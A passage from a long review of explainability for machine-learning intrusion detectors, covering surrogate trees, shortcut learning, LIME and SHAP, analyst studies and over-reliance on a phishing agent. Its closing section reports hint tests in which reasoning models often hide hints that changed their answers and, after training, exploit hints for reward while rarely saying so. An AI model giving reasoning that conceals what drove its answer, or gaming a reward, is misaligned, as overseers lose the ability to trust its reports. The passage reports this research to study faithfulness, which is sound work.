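Jacobs and colleagues also trained a random forest on CIC-IDS-2017, the dataset whose labelling errors Engelen and colleagues documented. They used its original features and reproduced the high scores other researchers had reported, including perfect precision and recall for Heartbleed.

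In a Heartbleed attack, the attacker sends a short message that claims to be longer than it is, and a vulnerable server fills the gap in its reply with data from its own memory. Trustee's pruned tree separated all the Heartbleed records with a single rule about the size of the largest packet the server sent back. The rule seems sensible because leaked memory makes replies large. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. The raw traffic showed that these totals were very high because the attack tool had never closed its connection between messages.

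They generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection once the server had leaked data. The forest detected none of them.

The researchers had kept the packet sizes, so the new replies were about as large as the old ones. Under the tree's rule on packet size, the forest should still have caught the attacks, but it missed them. It presumably relied on timing as well, which the small tree did not include. An auditor who read only the tree might have approved the detector for using a plausible feature.

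A third detector, nPrintML, received each bit of the packet headers as a separate feature, 4,480 in all, and had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. Trustee's tree relied mainly on the time-to-live field, a counter that each router reduces by one as it forwards a packet. The dataset's builders had launched the attacks from outside the network and generated harmless traffic inside it, so the counter revealed where a packet came from. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and retrained the model, then kept removing whichever features had become most important. With only the optional part of the TCP header left, F1 was still 0.990.

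On traffic from a university campus, nPrintML's average F1 was 0.282, and it missed all 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The labels for this test came from another intrusion detection system, Suricata, and may contain mistakes. But the port scans, in which an attacker looks for open services, provide a more specific explanation for the low score. According to the tree, nPrintML recognised a scan by the absence of a second packet. Most scans in its training data had only one packet, but most on the campus network had two.

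Jacobs and colleagues reported confirmed or possible faults in all seven published models they examined. They could study only models with public code and data, and they caution that these models are not representative of the field.

### When the surrogate is a poor imitation

Surrogates do not always work this well. *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2024) applied Trustee to four neural-network detectors. One was Kitsune, which learns what normal traffic looks like and gives higher scores to traffic that differs from it. Jacobs and colleagues had obtained a fidelity of 0.99 for Kitsune on recordings of Mirai, a botnet of household devices, and 0.94 after pruning. Kumar and Thing used the same recordings and got 0.786, with a tree of 133,377 nodes. Pruning cut the tree to a readable 19 nodes but lowered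 fidelity to 0.697.

The two teams prepared the data differently, which may explain part of the gap. Jacobs and colleagues drew equal numbers of harmless and malicious packets, while Kumar and Thing sampled 30% of recordings that were mostly malicious. A fidelity score is therefore specific to a particular model, dataset and sampling method, and an auditor should ask for all three.

For another detector, HorusEye, the unpruned tree had a fidelity of −1.365, meaning its squared errors were more than twice those of a tree that always output HorusEye's average score. Kumar and Thing still listed the features at the top of a HorusEye tree, but there is little reason to think they describe how HorusEye works. For most of the four detectors, the features that Trustee identified also conflicted with those from SHAP, a method for explaining individual decisions.

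Testing the detector directly was more informative. Trustee's tree had suggested that Kitsune relied on the volume of traffic, so Jacobs and colleagues spread the infected devices' packets out over time, and Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range of harmless traffic. Kumar and Thing repeated the test on HorusEye and found that its scores also fell, but by less. They could do this even though the surrogate had failed, because the test required only a suspicion about what the detector relied on and a way to query it.

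### Underspecification

A model can get a high test score for good or bad reasons. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. In intrusion detection, for example, some of these models may rely on what makes traffic malicious and others on patterns specific to one attack tool. The training process chooses between them only by their scores, which are nearly equal, so which model it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines the model's initial parameters.

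D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted which models would be more accurate on the pixelated ones.

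They found similar variation in medical and language models but did not test intrusion detectors. If detectors behave the same way, a vendor who retrains a model on identical data may get one with different weaknesses, even if its overall score is unchanged. An audit of the old version would then be weak evidence about the new one, which is a good reason to record the random seed along with the data and code.

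D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data that leads every successful model to the same shortcut. Retraining with several seeds can help to tell them apart. If all the models fail a realistic test to the same degree, the data are probably at fault, and if some fail much worse than others, the training process is underspecified. Jacobs and colleagues use "underspecification" more loosely, to include shortcuts caused by the data. The difference matters for repairs because retraining with a new seed will not remove a shortcut that the data cause in every model.

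Finding a shortcut is more informative than finding none. A claim that a detector recognises Heartbleed covers every realistic version of the attack, so the 1,000 missed attacks refute it. A tree without suspicious rules does not prove the claim, because the model may have other shortcuts that the tree did not need, as the VPN classifier did, or may fail on attacks that the dataset does not contain. Jacobs and colleagues therefore treat one such fault as proof that a model cannot be trusted, but do not conclude from a clean result that the model is trustworthy.

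Trustee does not identify shortcuts by itself, so an expert has to decide whether a suspicious rule makes sense before anyone rejects a model because of it. A very small tree may only mean that the task is easy and never needed machine learning. A confirmed fault refutes only the claim it concerns. For example, Jacobs and colleagues did not conclude from the Mirai test that Kitsune was unfit to detect other attacks.

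### Repairing the data with netUnicorn

People who build a detector can use a shortcut as a clue to what is wrong with their data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeated procedure in which developers train a model, look for shortcuts with an explanation tool, trace them to the way the data were collected, collect new data and train again. The program netUnicorn automates the collection, so changing an experiment takes a few lines of code.

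They tried it on password guessing against a web server. The training traffic came from a university campus, where they had placed more than 40 small computers, and the test traffic came from machines at three cloud providers. They trained four kinds of model each time and examined them with Trustee. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four models.

| Round | Top rule in the tree | F1, campus data | F1, cloud data |
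|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | Time to live at most 63 | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| First recollection | Server's initial TCP window at most 504 bytes | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Second recollection | Average size of client's segments at most 89 bytes | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

In the initial data, almost all the harmless traffic had the same time-to-live value because of the layout of the campus network. The models treated other values as signs of an attack, so most of their errors on the cloud data were false alarms. Beltiukov and colleagues then collected the data again with a more varied set of computers, and the models switched to another shortcut, the TCP window, which is the amount of data the server is ready to accept. When they collected the data a third time, they made the attack tool open a new connection for each guess and added more varied harmless traffic. The resulting tree relied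 on packet sizes, which can plausibly distinguish repeated login attempts from normal use.

In each of the first two rounds, all four kinds of model had the same rule at the top of their trees. This suggests a fault in the data rather than an accident of training. It also helps explain why the models' scores fell on their own campus network, since they could no longer rely on shortcuts in the data.

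Deleting the suspicious feature, time to live, was less effective, though it is a quick repair that an engineer might try first. With the feature removed from the initial data, F1 on the cloud data ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, depending on the model. Doubling the data without changing the collection method gave F1 scores of 0.51 to 0.57, because the added data contained the same shortcut.

The final scores may be somewhat too high, because Beltiukov and colleagues saw the cloud scores after each round and considered them when deciding whether a feature was a shortcut. The attacks in both networks also came from the same tool. When they switched to another tool, F1 fell to between 0.81 and 0.87, then recovered to between 0.91 and 0.96 after they added attacks from the new tool to the training data. They do not claim to have removed every shortcut. An auditor would want a final test on a network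 and an attack tool that the developers had never used.

### Looking inside larger traffic models

Many recent traffic classifiers are based on the design of language models. Developers first train an encoder on large amounts of unlabelled traffic. The encoder is a neural network that turns each packet or connection into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then add a small classifier and train it for a particular task with labelled examples. In theory, the encoder learns how network traffic works, and the classifier can build on this.

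Zhao, Dettori and colleagues tested this idea in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (2025). In their hardest task, a model had to identify which of 120 websites an encrypted packet belonged to. Developers had usually split individual packets at random between training and test data, so packets from the same connection could end up in both. TCP numbers each connection's packets from a random starting point, so packets from one connection have similar numbers. A model can therefore match a test packet to a connection from its training data and copy the label.

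The table gives results for ET-BERT, a well-known model of this type. Zhao and colleagues trained the encoder along with the classifier, except where the table lists the encoder as frozen (left unchanged).

| Test of ET-BERT on 120 websites | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| Packets split at random, encoder started from random parameters | 97.1% |
| Packets split at random, packet numbers and timestamps scrambled in test data only | 19.5% |
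| Packets split at random, packet numbers and timestamps scrambled in all data | 52.2% |
| Whole connections kept together | 28.0% |
| Whole connections kept together, encoder frozen | 10.9% |

The fall from 97.4% to 28.0% reflects both the leak and differences in the composition of the training sets. Scrambling the numbers in the test data is a cleaner experiment because the trained model stays the same, and it reduced accuracy to 19.5%. Just as damaging, replacing everything ET-BERT had learned from unlabelled traffic with random parameters reduced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

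Zhao and colleagues also examined the embeddings. For each packet, they found the five packets with the most similar embeddings and counted how many came from the same website. With the original encoder, 71% of packets had no neighbour from the same website. After full training, all five neighbours came from the same website for 97% of packets. A shortcut can also produce neatly organised embeddings, so this result alone does not prove that the model had learned to recognise websites. The packets had been easy to match by connection, and the scrambling experiment showed that the model depended heavily on that.

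The frozen-encoder test resembles probing, a method researchers use on large language models. They train a small classifier on a model's activations to see whether it can recover some fact about the input. If it can, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes, much as Jacobs and colleagues altered bytes in the input. These methods can test a specific suspicion about a large model, such as whether it stores the start time of a connection and acts on it, but they do not produce a complete list of what the model relies on.

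The negative results do not apply to every model or task. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models whole connections instead of single packets and trained the encoders fully, a larger model called netFound identified the website 90.8% of the time, even with connections kept apart. Its accuracy with a frozen encoder was 28.0%, so most of its accuracy came from training the encoder on the labelled task. In a simpler test of whether traffic came from malware, every model scored at least 97.6% with a frozen encoder, so that test gives a buyer little help in choosing between them.

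The way developers present traffic to a model may be part of the problem. Huang and Yang (2026), in *Where Do Flow Semantics Reside?*, attribute the poor results of frozen encoders to flattening traffic into a sequence of bytes, which discards the meaning that network protocols give each field. Their alternative, FlowSem-MAE, arranges the fields in a table. With separate columns for the transport protocol and the hardware address, a classifier could not confuse the two as the VPN classifier did, and a person inspecting it would at least know what each input meant. A table does not prevent shortcuts, however, since the time-to-live values that misled the password-guessing detectors already had their own column.

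## What does an explanation of a single alert show, and does it help analysts?

A person can understand how the detector works in general and still not know what to make of its 02:47 alert. To interpret the alert, she needs both the record of the decision and the reason for it, which are the two parts of decision transparency.

If a firm stores every input and every version of the model, an investigator can reproduce an alert's score years later, even if nobody can explain it. An explanation without a record is much less useful. An analyst may remember that her screen showed an unusual port as the reason for an alert, but she cannot check this unless the firm kept the port number that the model received.

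### The decision record

The record of the 02:47 alert should contain the raw connection data, the version of the feature-extraction code, the model's input and version, the score, the threshold and the analyst's response. It should state who was responsible for each action and when it happened. If software cut the computer off automatically, the person responsible is whoever approved the rule for doing so. An auditor can test the record by running the stored input through the stored model. If the score is 0.74 instead of the recorded 0.91, something is missing from the record.

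Reproducing a score from a detector that remembers past events requires a record of more than the event itself. Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, added explanations to KAIROS, a detector that turns a computer's activity log into a graph. The nodes are programs, files and network connections, and the edges are events, such as a program opening a file. KAIROS keeps a running summary of each node's history, uses it to predict the type of each event, and gives high anomaly scores to events it predicts badly. The same event can therefore get different scores at different times, and a log of the event alone is not enough to reproduce them. Dhanuka and Rastogi stored the surrounding graph and the state of the nodes with each event. But they could not find the random seeds used to train the original KAIROS, and warned that their scores might differ slightly from the published ones.

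Their program writes a report for each period it explains, with the time range, the number of events, the threshold, the suspicious nodes and the most important edges. The listed fields cover much of the machine's part of the record but do not include the analyst's decision.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) recommends logging which explanations an analyst opened before acting, as evidence of due diligence. Such a log could matter in a dispute, but it would not show whether the analyst read the explanations. Of the participants shown only the system's confidence, 42% said they had glanced at it and rarely inspected the details.

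### Counterfactuals and LIME

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, if the model gives the 02:47 upload a score of 0.62 when its start time is changed to 14:00, the explanation would be that the same connection at 14:00 would not have triggered an alert. Anyone who can query the model can check this by submitting the altered record.

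However, most alerts have many counterfactuals. A smaller upload or a different port might also have brought the score below 0.80, so the software has to choose which change to show. Some changes are impossible, such as sending all 40 megabytes in one packet. A useful counterfactual changes only a few features, by amounts that could occur in real traffic.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead estimates how much each feature contributed. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, describe how it works. The software makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of features set to zero, and runs them through the model. It then chooses the linear model *g* that minimises

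Σ π(*x*ᵢ) (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ᵢ))²,

where *f* is the original model, *x*ᵢ is an altered copy and the weight π(*x*ᵢ) depends on how closely the copy resembles the original input. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. Like Trustee's trees, *g* is a surrogate, but it only has to imitate the model near one alert.

Setting a feature to zero does not always remove it. If a model stores start time as minutes after midnight, zero means midnight, so the altered copy of the 02:47 upload still takes place at night. LIME could then underestimate how much the model relies on start time. LIME also alters the copies at random, so two runs on the same alert can produce different explanations.

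### SHAP, with a worked example

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payout is the score. Let *N* be the set of all *n* features, and *v*(*S*) the model's score when it has only the features in the set *S*. The attribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

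where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature *i* joins the set. The first is a weight that makes the result an average over every order in which one could add the features.

Take a detector with two features, port and byte count. Its score is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with the port alone, 0.50 with the byte count alone and 0.90 with both. There are two possible orders:

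| Order | Rise due to port | Rise due to byte count |
|---|---|---|
| Port first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Byte count first | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The attributions are 0.30 for the port and 0.50 for the byte count. They sum to 0.80, which equals the rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

Removing one feature at a time overstates the total effect. Without the port, the score falls by 0.40, from 0.90 to 0.50, and without the byte count it falls by 0.60, to 0.30. These drops add up to 1.00, more than the whole rise of 0.80, because the features reinforce each other. The port alone adds 0.20, the byte count alone adds 0.40, and having both adds a further 0.20, which the Shapley formula splits equally. An analyst who sees only the final attributions cannot tell that there was a joint effect, although the combination of a large upload and an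 unusual port may be what she should investigate.

The software needs four scores for two features but more than 10²⁴ for 80, roughly the number in CIC-IDS-2017, so in practice it estimates the attributions from a sample. Most models cannot accept a blank, so to compute a score "without the port", the software usually fills in a reference value, such as zero or a typical value from past traffic. A different reference value can produce different attributions, so a firm that wants to reproduce an explanation should store the reference values too.

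The attributions describe the model and do not establish that an attack occurred. They would be 0.30 and 0.50 whether the upload contained stolen files or the firm's own backup. They also do not show that the model should have relied on the port. If the 02:47 detector learned the start-time shortcut, an accurate SHAP explanation would give start time a large attribution. A designer could use that to find the fault, but an analyst might mistake it for evidence against the employee.

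### Six tests for explanation methods

LIME and SHAP, in their general form, need only black-box access, while other methods use the model's parameters. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a reference input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes shares of it back through the network, keeping the total constant from layer to layer.

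Warnecke and colleagues applied six explanation methods to four neural-network detectors, two for Android malware, one for malicious PDF files and one for vulnerable source code. Their explanations often differed. One piece of code copied too much data into a block of memory. LIME highlighted the copying instruction and counted an earlier instruction, which fills another block with characters, as evidence against a vulnerability. Integrated gradients highlighted the earlier instruction. A programmer would prefer LIME's explanation, since the flaw is in the copying. But the detector may have flagged the code because of the earlier instruction, in which case integrated gradients explained the detector better.

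To choose between methods, Warnecke and colleagues proposed six tests:

| Test | What a good method does | An example from their study |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Ranks highest the features whose removal changes the output most | Integrated gradients performed best overall |
| Sparsity | Gives high relevance to only a few features | For one app, LRP marked 14 features and LEMNA 2,048 |
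| Completeness | Produces a usable explanation for every possible input | SHAP returned only zeros for a harmless app |
| Stability | Gives the same explanation on every run | LEMNA ranked a PDF file's features differently in two runs |
| Efficiency | Does not hold up the analyst's work | LEMNA needed about an hour for the largest app |
| Robustness | Prevents an attacker from changing the explanation independently of the decision | They relied on earlier research, which had demonstrated such attacks |

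LEMNA, which appears three times in the table, is a black-box method that its developers designed specifically for security.

To measure descriptive accuracy, Warnecke and colleagues removed the *k* highest-ranked features and recorded the model's remaining score for its original verdict. They plotted this score as *k* grew and took the area under the curve, so lower values are better. On one of the Android detectors, integrated gradients scored 0.499 and LRP 0.504, while the other four methods scored between 0.858 and 0.983. An analyst using one of those four would have seen features that hardly affected the verdict. The test has a weakness, because an app with dozens of features set to zero may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone can change the model's output.

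SHAP's row of zeros came from the way it samples. The Android detector had far more features typical of harmless apps than of malware, so random changes to the harmless app never altered the verdict, and SHAP had no change to attribute to any feature. Warnecke and colleagues included completeness because an attacker might craft inputs that cause such failures.

Researchers still use the six tests, but not always with the same definitions. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) tests completeness by changing the top two features in small steps to see whether the explanation changes, but this measures a different property from the original completeness test. Buyers should also check whether a quoted figure measures the explanations. *L-XAIDS* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) reports 85% accuracy for a LIME-based framework, but this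 is its accuracy in classifying attacks.

### Explaining real intrusion alerts

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) tested four explanation methods on alerts from the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology. Suricata, a signature-based detector, produced the alerts over 60 days in early 2022, and people labelled groups of them important or irrelevant. The researchers took 10,000 examples of each label and trained a neural network on 80% of them. It classified 3,985 of the remaining 4,000 correctly, though real alerts are not split evenly between the two labels.

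They then scored explanations for 2,000 alerts on four measures. For faithfulness, they replaced random groups of features with a baseline value and measured how well the features' attributions predicted the change in the model's output. Sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation between nearly identical alerts, and complexity is higher when an explanation spreads its attributions over many features. The centre's analysts had named five features as important, and the last measure is the share of these that a method also ranked highly. The methods included DeepLIFT, which compares an input with a reference input and divides the difference in output among the features.

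| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | Overlap with analysts' features (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 3.03 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.47 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.17 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | under 0.01 | 2.26 | 0.68 |

DeepLIFT did best on every measure except complexity. Integrated gradients had the lowest faithfulness, although Warnecke and colleagues had found it the most accurate of their six methods. These results do not contradict each other, because the two teams used different detectors, data and tests. However, a vendor cannot justify its choice of method by citing a study of someone else's detector. DeepLIFT's faithfulness also varied considerably between alerts (standard deviation 0.27), and an analyst reading the explanation of a single alert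 does not know whether it is one of the poor ones.

Overlap with the analysts' features is harder to interpret. A method that ignored the model and always listed those five features would get a perfect score, while a faithful explanation of a model that relied on a shortcut would get a low one. Kalakoti and colleagues also measured the proportion of the total attribution that went to the five features. DeepLIFT's average of 0.78 is probably best ignored, because the standard deviation was 25.28. The formula divides by a total in which positive and negative attributions can cancel out, so a few alerts with totals near zero may have produced enormous values.

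### Explaining an attack with an activity graph

PROVEX, by Dhanuka and Rastogi, explains an alert with events that an analyst can look up in the log, whereas an attribution such as "byte count: 0.50" gives her little to investigate. They tested it on an attack in DARPA's CADETS dataset, in which a web server started a command shell. The shell then handled a suspicious file and connected to an outside address. The detector, KAIROS, gave high anomaly scores to 10,833 of the 118,635 events, far too many to read.

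PROVEX ranked the web server starting the shell as the top event. When Dhanuka and Rastogi removed that event from the graph, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared. Removing only the file event lowered the score by 52%, and removing only the outside connection lowered it by 41%. Each of these removals also stopped the alert. Removing each of two events that PROVEX had ranked low changed the score by only 3% and 1%. The three large falls add up to 171%, so the effects overlap, as those of the port and byte count did.

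Dhanuka and Rastogi also tested whole explanations. Removing all the edges in an explanation reduced the probability KAIROS gave its original prediction by 0.82, while keeping only those edges reduced it by 0.15, so the explanations contained most of what KAIROS had used. These results come from one attack on one computer, and the researchers did not run a formal study with analysts. Their method takes a few seconds per event, so explaining a whole alert can take tens of seconds.

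### What analysts want and what they can explain

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) examines analysts' views of the alarms that security tools produce and concludes that future tools should generate "interpretable and meaningful alarms". *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on screening alerts, helps explain the demand. It cites one operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, and describes analysts who cope by suppressing whole groups of alerts, skimming by severity or relying too much on a tool's severity score. Studies of analysts' opinions can identify such problems, but they cannot establish that an explanation would improve decisions.

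Analysts also have trouble explaining their own decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of an operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees had to decide whether each alarm indicated a true security problem and justify their decision. They decided correctly in 83% of cases, but rarely gave a correct justification.

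This was a small study at one centre, but it suggests that experienced people recognise familiar alarms without being able to say how. If so, a list of features that analysts call important is a doubtful standard for judging explanations. The reason an analyst gives in a decision record may also be poor even when the decision is good, so an auditor should compare it with the stored evidence before relying on it.

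### Trust, accuracy and speed

Explanations can increase people's trust in a system without improving their decisions, so experiments need to measure the two separately. Rajhans tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The "combined" style showed the system's confidence and let people open a written reason.

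| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Accuracy and trust rose together here, but written reasons were a partial exception. People read them fastest, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans calls the trust measure "trust calibration", which normally means trusting a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. But the scores come from a questionnaire about trust, so someone who trusted the system even when it was wrong could also score high.

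Every condition in the experiment included an explanation, so it cannot show that any of the four styles is better than no explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also cautions that 24 participants are too few for broad conclusions.

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested *ContextBuddy*, an assistant that chooses which information to show for each alert. It learned from simulated analysts because records of real investigations are scarce. The human experiment had 13 participants, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion detection system. They classified four alerts with all the features on screen and four with only the features ContextBuddy had selected.

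Participants classified 86.5% of alerts correctly when they saw only the selected features, compared with 65.4% when they saw all the features. They also took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. Yet they reported slightly less trust in the explanations, with an average score of 4.95 instead of 5.23, so a firm that asked only about trust might have chosen the display that made participants slower and less accurate.

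Accuracy rose from 34 correct answers out of 52 to 45. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from false alarms raised by the underlying classifier. No participant classified the false alarm correctly with all the features on screen. Each condition included only one false alarm, so the result could depend heavily on which alerts Singh and colleagues chose.

Participants apparently saw SHAP explanations in both conditions, so the experiment tested whether selecting information helps, not whether having an explanation does. In a third condition, participants could switch between the selected features and the full set. Their accuracy dropped back to 65.4%, and they took 183 seconds per alert. This condition always came last, so they may have been tired, but having more information available did not help them.

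### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when one's own checks would have revealed a mistake. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the best measurement of it among security analysts. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Microsoft, where Bono works, has an AI agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Bono recruited 167 outside analysts and gave each 25 emails to classify.

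One group of 52 analysts worked without the agent. Another group of 56 saw its verdicts and could open its brief written reasons. Bono also told them how accurate the agent was, including that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so for each analyst, Bono changed its verdict on one malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a reason that fitted a harmless email of a similar kind.

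| Agent's verdict | Mistakes with the agent | Mistakes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| Correctly "not malicious" | 14% | 35% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly "malicious" | 12% | 18% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Analysts with the agent were far more likely to let a malicious email through when the agent had cleared it. They had reason to rely on it, since 19 of the 20 emails it cleared in each queue were harmless. On average, an analyst with the agent correctly cleared about four more harmless emails per queue and missed about 0.3 more malicious ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much damage a missed email can do.

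Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That may be right, but each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

Bono estimates that analysts could still find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they reviewed only the emails that the agent had flagged. About 83% of this gain came from the shorter queue, and only 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons. If the agent had a precision and recall of 80% and a fifth of emails were malicious, they would find 3.1 times as many. Bono recommends the shorter queue partly because analysts tend to agree with the agent when it clears an email. But in his experiment, they caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. With the shorter queue, analysts would never see those emails.

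The experiment does not show how much of the over-reliance came from the written reasons, because the same group also saw the verdicts and the accuracy figures. The reasons were in a separate file, which some analysts may not have opened. Bono also made sure that the false reasons did not obviously conflict with the emails, whereas an agent's real mistakes might include a detail that reveals the error.

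Plausible reasons may still mislead analysts. An explanation of the 02:47 alert might list a large upload, an unusual port and a start time in the middle of the night. Each item matches the data the model received, and together they suggest theft. An analyst who doubted a bare score of 0.91 might now be convinced, even though it was late morning in Tokyo, where the upload took place. The explanation would still pass a test of faithfulness, because the model did rely on those features.

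Dhanuka and Rastogi saw something similar in data from after the attack. KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless maintenance activity, and PROVEX correctly identified the events that had caused the high scores. Dhanuka and Rastogi acknowledge that such an explanation might justify a false alarm. It might also help an analyst see that the model had only reacted to unusual maintenance, but she would need to know what the maintenance staff had been doing.

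### Explanations that analysts can check

Explanations can still help when they fit the investigation and give the analyst something to check. For the 02:47 alert, a useful screen would show the start time in both Coordinated Universal Time and Tokyo time, the computer's usual upload sizes, and whether the destination appears in the firm's backup schedule. The analyst could spot the clock problem from the two start times. The screen would not need to explain the model in detail.

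Rajhans also recommends showing evidence against an alert and known gaps in the training data, such as a missing type of device. One participant called counterfactuals "the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched my mental model". Counterfactuals required more effort than written reasons, but people who used them made more correct decisions. Singh and colleagues went further with a system that showed evidence for and against each type of attack but left the choice to the participant, without recommending an answer.

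*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an attempt to build this kind of help into a working operations centre. Researchers who worked there as analysts noticed that their colleagues repeatedly collected evidence from several systems, then made a decision that depended on knowledge of the organisation. They built an AI companion that gathers the evidence and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the decision. Two of the researchers used it on their own alerts until they were comfortable relying on its output to close cases. Experienced analysts were then briefed on its limitations and data sources, and could choose to use it over a four-month period.

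An analyst can check evidence the companion gathers against its source, which she cannot do with a SHAP value. But she may not notice what the companion missed, and a finished draft can discourage her from looking further. Experienced volunteers are probably the least likely to accept a draft uncritically, so a good result with them would not guarantee that newcomers could use the companion safely.

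Evidence from working operations centres is still rare, and Ndichu and colleagues found it in only a small subset of their 87 core studies. A firm can run its own test by giving explanations to only half its analysts and recording missed attacks, false alarms and time taken separately. The test has to include alerts that the detector got wrong, because otherwise an explanation that merely persuades analysts to agree with the detector would look like an improvement.

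## Can a language model's written reasoning serve as a record of its decision?

Unlike the detectors described so far, language models can write out their reasons in plain English. Security teams use them in agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a log search and reading the results before continuing. Bono tested an agent that sorts suspicious emails. With the right permissions, an agent can also isolate a computer before any analyst has looked at the alert.

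Suppose an agent had handled the 02:47 alert. Before acting, it might have written that it would disconnect the computer because the upload took place at night, the server was unfamiliar and the backup schedule listed nothing for that hour. An investigator would be glad to find this text in the decision record. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* that analysts demand clear reasoning partly to understand how something went wrong.

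Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It differs from a post-hoc explanation because the model writes it before answering, and the answer can depend on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the process in two steps. Given an input *x*, the model *M* first generates the reasoning *c* and then the answer *y*:

*c* ~ *M*(· | *x*), then *y* ~ *M*(· | *x*, *c*).

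The second step uses *x* as well as *c*, so something in the input can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the output. The agent's account of the 02:47 alert could be sensible, and even correct about the upload, without being faithful.

### The hint test

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. The usual method is to supply it themselves:

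1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic used this test in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so greater detail did not indicate greater faithfulness. In a further experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for a higher score but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

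Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the overall rate was 69.7%. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier test. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

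The results depend heavily on the definition. Young scored the same cases in two ways. The first used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second used software to search for telltale phrases such as "professor believes", then had three language models judge the cases where it found none. The table covers five of the six hints and omits the one that only reordered the answers.

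| Hint | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
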